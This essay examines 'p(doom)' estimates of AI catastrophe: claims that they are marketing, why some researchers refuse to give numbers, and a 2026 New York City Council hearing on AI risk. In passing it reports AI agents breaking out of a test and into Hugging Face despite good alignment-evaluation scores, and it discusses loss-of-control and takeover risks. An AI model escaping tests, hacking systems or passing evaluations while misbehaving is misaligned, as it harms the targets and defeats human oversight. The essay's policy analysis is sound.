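Saying that a product might destroy the world makes it sound very powerful. *The psychology of AI doom*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists several ways to profit from that impression. Founders can attract investors, and large companies can persuade governments to put heavy rules on smaller competitors and on open models. Anyone can get easy publicity, or promise that their own AI will be the safe one. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt, but says that breathless talk of doom inflates the claims of the companies selling AI.

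People with more to sell seem to give lower figures, the reverse of what we would expect if p(doom) were mainly a sales technique. Yudkowsky and Hendrycks, who are among the most worried, work at non-profits. Andreessen invests in AI companies and says 0%. Huang, who sells them chips, also said 0%, though only for the years to 2030, and LeCun gave his figure of below 0.01% while he worked for Meta. The worried have incentives too, since non-profits need donors and authors need readers. But commercial interest can push an estimate down at least as easily as up, because companies don't want regulators to ban their products.

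Academics and people who leave companies are a better test of whether the warnings are marketing. Bengio and Russell gave theirs as university professors. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers, which is hard to explain as advertising for Google. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, published by the conservative website The Daily Wire, was still suspicious of him and treated his media appearances as a pitch for government regulation. That may be accurate, since he openly wants regulation, but campaigning to slow AI companies down isn't marketing for them.

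Coxon also denied that he was overstating what his colleagues believe. Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "not at all an exaggeration" that the people who found these companies and build the technology think human extinction is possible. He hadn't been at Anthropic long, so his word alone wouldn't settle the question. Fortune (2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher who still worked there, called his account "broadly accurate". Benton's statement is useful evidence of what staff believe, but it is a weaker reply to the marketing charge because current employees may gain if the company looks important.

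In late September reporters obtained a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times notes that it warned of "existential risks to humanity". Both sides can cite this warning. A company selling shares is unlikely to choose that phrase to attract cautious investors such as pension funds. But lawyers list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because investors can sue over one that the company left out, so the warning doesn't show that the directors are worried.

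Some of the companies' harshest critics think the fear is sincere. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport attributes the laboratories' behaviour to "ideological commitments" and calls their staff "far too weird" for anyone to expect them to reform, though he doesn't believe in superintelligence himself. The blogger Sean Goedecke explains why a sincere believer might keep building. Many researchers think the first superintelligence will be able to stop every rival project, by hacking, persuasion or drone strikes. For someone who believes this and trusts his own team more than the others, fear is a reason to work faster.

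If alarming talk about AI helps a company's marketing, the company has less reason to discourage employees who sincerely believe it, so the public may hear more from them than from their less worried colleagues. This weaker version of the charge is quite plausible. It would explain why some warnings are so prominent, but not where the belief came from, since Legg and Yudkowsky were discussing extinction by AI years before companies were selling chatbots.

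In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that during the alarm of 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, used language reminiscent of religion, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He sounds a little like Khlaaf and Vermeer. He may be right, but a chief executive who criticises the alarmists also makes his own warnings look sober, so even this passage could serve the company.

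### What a government can still use

P(doom) has no method behind it and no way to be tested, which is enough to rule it out as an input to a government's cost-benefit calculation. In the example of the $10 billion programme, the spending would be justified at a probability of 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in a million, and no forecaster can show that one of these is right and the other wrong. At 1%, the same calculation would justify spending up to $8 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should make people believe in God.

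The wide range of expert opinion is a weaker objection. It casts doubt on the precision of any single figure, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Aryeh Englander, the doctoral student who had explained the term to Marcus, made this point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can forecast such things. They had promised to argue for the claim in a later essay, but in this one they support it no better than others support an estimate of 10%.

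The complaints about borrowed authority and marketing are reasons to distrust a speaker, but they don't change how dangerous AI is. Even if every executive's p(doom) were marketing, a government would still have to decide what to do about AI systems that broke out of a test and hacked another company.

Both sides can agree on much of the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepted this but wanted the policies to help if the risk is high, too. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an editorial that finds no expert consensus behind the extinction scenarios, still asks Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents in confidence, to clarify who pays when AI harms outsiders, and to fund the testing of high-risk models. A legislator could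 vote for all three whether their p(doom) was 0.01% or 50%. A ban on superintelligence is different because its supporters have to show that the danger is large enough to justify it, which they can't do by citing a percentage.

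## Leaders and researchers who decline to give a number

If a percentage can't justify a law, people asked for their odds may do better not to give a number. Several of the best-known people in AI already decline, for different reasons, and listeners can still learn more from some of them than from others.

### "Big enough to take seriously"

In a February 2024 interview, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, would say only that the risk was "worth researching really carefully". Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously" in October 2025. People who compile P(doom) estimates list both men's answers as ">0%", which would also describe Ng's estimate of one in ten million.

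The original words are a little more informative than the cell. Altman's phrase rules out a risk too small to act on, but a risk worth acting on can still be very small. In the earlier example, a $10 billion safety programme was worth its cost at any chance of extinction above 1 in 80,000. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 50,000 could therefore call the danger big enough to take seriously, and so could someone who put it at 50%. Pichai's answer to Fridman, that the underlying risk was "pretty high", is similarly imprecise.

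Some people gave figures and then stopped, as Amodei had by September 2026. He didn't say his 25% estimate was wrong, so lists of estimates can fairly keep it if they include its date.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, has explained his refusal more plainly than the executives have. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes him telling an interviewer that he wasn't sure enough of his answer, and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. Low confidence is a weak reason by itself, since a probability is supposed to express uncertainty. His second reason is better, given what happened to Christiano's figures after Christiano mentioned them on a podcast.

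### Yudkowsky's case against the question

Lists give Yudkowsky a p(doom) of over 95%, and he co-wrote a book that predicts everyone's death. He also thinks people should stop asking for p(doom). He compares it to an astrological sign and makes four other objections in the thread that the LessWrong post reproduces.

He wants "action-conditional doom", the chance of doom if people take a particular action. His book's title has this form because it states what follows if anyone builds superintelligence. To get an overall figure, he would also have to guess whether governments will stop everyone from building it. Suppose he is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and sees a 5% chance of a worldwide ban that holds. His p(doom) is then 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94%. If a treaty came to look more likely and he raised the chance of a ban to 30%, his p(doom) would fall to 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 69%, even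 though his view of how dangerous superintelligence is hadn't changed.

He also objects that people with the same number can have wildly different pictures of what will happen.

He also objects that forcing your intuitions into these numbers, which he calls "pretty rough log-odds", may do violence to your own mind, so he avoids it. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so each doubling of the odds is an equal step. Suppose a person's gut feeling is only accurate to within a factor of four in the odds. If she says 50%, her considered view could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and if she says 95%, it could be from about 83% to 99%. He has had this doubt since at least 2008, when he published an essay called *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*.

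LessWrong user Orthonormal replied that Yudkowsky had helped start the fashion with "Death with Dignity", an April Fools' post in which he described humanity's chance of success as remote and discussed it in terms of log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about fighting for *changes* in log-odds and never gave an absolute number. The distinction is fair, because someone can believe that a project would double humanity's odds of survival without knowing whether they would rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 or from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. Another reader recalled that people in the San Francisco Bay Area were asking for p(doom) before the post came out.

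Finally, he says most people have never had the basic training in calibration needed to give such a number meaningfully. A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Training would help people avoid beginners' mistakes, but nobody can practise predicting extinction by making repeated forecasts and checking the results, so this objection applies to trained forecasters too.

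One commenter thought it would be "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate of AI takeover when discussing the risk, especially for someone as opinionated as Yudkowsky. Numbers also let listeners check whether a speaker's beliefs are consistent. But Yudkowsky hardly hides his opinion. The list's entry for him, over 95%, is a decent guide to how worried he is, though it doesn't show that he rejects giving such estimates.

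He would rather people asked, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" A reader who believes nobody can reliably align superintelligence gave two answers. If human-level AI requires models far larger than today's, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If somebody could reach human-level AI by adapting existing models for under $50 million, perhaps no policy would be enough. A regulator could learn from these answers which policy the reader wants and which technical fact it depends on, but could learn neither from "My p(doom) is 90%."

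Readers asked whose policy Yudkowsky's question meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero. One complained that quibbling over "prevent" was like answering a question about how to fix a door by pointing out that a new hinge only *probably* fixes it. Another replied that doors are much easier than the future, and compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France for the next 50 years. Yudkowsky's question is also harder to answer on the spot, which may be why people still use p(doom) despite his complaints.

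### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked four AI companies to give a number under oath. The council sat as a Committee of the Whole, with all 51 members, for the first time since 2022, according to Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*. The council was considering ten bills. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* describes proposals to let people sue AI companies, ensure that a human operator can shut systems down, and encourage whistleblowers.

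Meta agreed to attend, but Menin said the council had to threaten Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with subpoenas before they would. Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite being subpoenaed. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that SpaceX wrote to say it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. Menin said the council would go to court.

Menin asked each company representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) gives the fullest version of the reply from Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations. Dwyer said she didn't know, and didn't think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." She said companies should not train models without "an extremely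 strong case that we can keep under human control". Menin called this reply "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and said the commitment to safety did.

According to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*, Shane Cahill, Meta's AI policy director for legislation, said he didn't have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him. Menin told the panel that being unable to quantify such serious risks was "troubling at best". She concluded that "no company here" could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. The other two companies sent Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and Alice Friend, Google's director of AI and emerging technology policy. Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and spoke of doing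 "the science of mitigating the risks", and Friend supported a comprehensive federal framework.

Three former employees of AI companies were more willing to talk about likelihood, though mostly in words:

| Witness | Event | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI | Something catastrophic | "I don't know" |
| Shane Cahill, Meta | The worst case | No framework to hand |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Humanity loses control to AI, on the current path | "More likely than not" |
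| Jacob Coxon | Human extinction | It "could" follow |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | The industry is building a misaligned AI that becomes an adversary | "Reasonably high chance" |

Coxon gave no odds when he resigned in September, but he later called a loss of control "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%. He still put no figure on extinction. He testified voluntarily and called the companies "extremely reckless". He said that AI now writes most of their code and that people no longer check it very carefully.

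Turner testified remotely under subpoena. He used his phrase when Menin asked how to balance AI development against the race with China, and he called misaligned AI "everyone's adversary". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". RadarOnline had given the same fraction as the chance of AI killing humanity, though people could survive a takeover. Turner also told the council that he had sent Hassabis 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and that Google signed the deal while its policy executives were still looking at them.

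Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, put his p(doom) at 70 to 80% in 2025. His testimony, also given under subpoena, was more useful than that figure. He said companies were already poor at noticing misalignment and would soon be much worse, so they might think they had solved the problem when they had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". According to him, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations, and OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. He didn't accept competition with China as an excuse for letting American companies risk people's lives.

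### Does the number matter?

Dwyer's first answer was better than Menin acknowledged. A number matters to a decision only if some plausible value would change the decision. If 1% is already far too high and the true figure is between 1% and 20%, working out exactly where it falls would be a waste of time. Bengio argues similarly that even a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

But OpenAI trains powerful models. Under Dwyer's own rule, it must think it has an extremely strong case that it can control each of them, which seems hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of catastrophe. So she implied an upper limit while declining to give a number. Menin could have asked her to confirm that limit and show the evidence.

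Dwyer might have replied that the limit applies to each model separately. It would then have to be very low. If OpenAI trained 20 models over the years and wanted the combined risk to stay below 1%, each could carry a risk of at most

1 − 0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.05%,

or one in 2,000, assuming that the risks are independent. Nobody has a test that could show this. Kokotajlo's account of the Hugging Face agents suggests that good scores on existing tests don't even show that a model will behave.

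Menin's question didn't help, because it named no event or period, and a witness could even have taken it to be about how many people would die. She did better when she raised a remark by Altman that Politico had published the day before. Dugan reported in the Wall Street Journal that she asked why the public should accept Altman's view that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. A company can consistently tolerate scams and refuse to tolerate extinction, but a legislator still needs to know where between them it draws the line.

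### Who gains from a refusal

A company has a legitimate reason not to answer. Any figure Dwyer gave would have been someone's guess, but it would have sounded like a measurement because she was speaking under oath for OpenAI. If she had said 2%, headlines would probably have said that OpenAI admitted to a 2% chance of killing everyone, regardless of which event she meant. A reassuring figure might have been worse, because legislators could have relied on it.

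One commenter on the LessWrong post says they never put numbers in their posts there, because about half the discussion would then be about the number. The commenter compares exchanging p(doom) estimates to two people telling each other the average of a list. If both say "seven", they assume they agree, although their lists may have no entries in common. Before the exchange, they at least knew that they didn't know what was on each other's lists.

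However, a company risks almost nothing by saying "we take this seriously," because nobody can quote it back in a television advertisement or show later that it was wrong. The company witnesses in New York were also vague about things they could have known. Ya Libnan reports that Menin was frustrated by the lack of direct answers about legal liability when an AI model causes serious financial harm or death. Fear of false precision can't explain that, because liability is a legal question that doesn't require a forecast.

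Refusals can distort the public record too. Suppose seven out of ten researchers privately put the odds of catastrophe at 3% but decline to say so because they don't trust the figure, while the other three say 50%. The published figures average 50%, but all ten opinions average about 17%. The bias could also run the other way. Coxon claims that senior people at AI companies speak more mildly to the press than in private, and if he is right, the missing figures may be high.

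A researcher like Nanda can defend refusing to give a number more easily than a company can, because the public loses little if one scientist keeps a guess to himself. OpenAI decides whether to train its next model, so people who may bear the consequences can reasonably ask what it would count as too dangerous. Several participants in Schumer's forum asked this without giving percentages of their own.

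### Other ways to answer

The LessWrong post suggests giving a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y%", because people understand "probably" and "very unlikely" in different ways. But a range needs an explanation. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave 5 to 50% in October 2026, "depending on the definition of doom", so he could narrow his range by choosing a definition. Irving's 50% is the middle of a range of 10 to 90% that he couldn't narrow any further without new evidence.

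The post also recommends separating the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the chance all things considered. A commenter objected that techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds it, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger, and that others would quote it as a forecast anyway. Something similar happened to Coxon's testimony when Gioino's headline and Stan's both kept "more likely than not" but left out "on the current path". Both headlines did name the right event, loss of control, unlike coverage of Christiano's 50% in 2023.

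Speakers can also compare AI with a risk that people already accept or reject. One reader tells ordinary people only that the danger is above 1%, and adds that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing on its next flight would not take off. Another proposes keeping the risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Like Dwyer, both readers set a standard without requiring an exact estimate, but neither explains how anyone would show that a company had met it.

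A different reader suggested a reply to people who offer their number: "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?" Menin could have adapted this question by asking all four companies which test result would make them stop training a model. They would have answered on the record and under oath, and the council could have checked later whether they kept to their answers.
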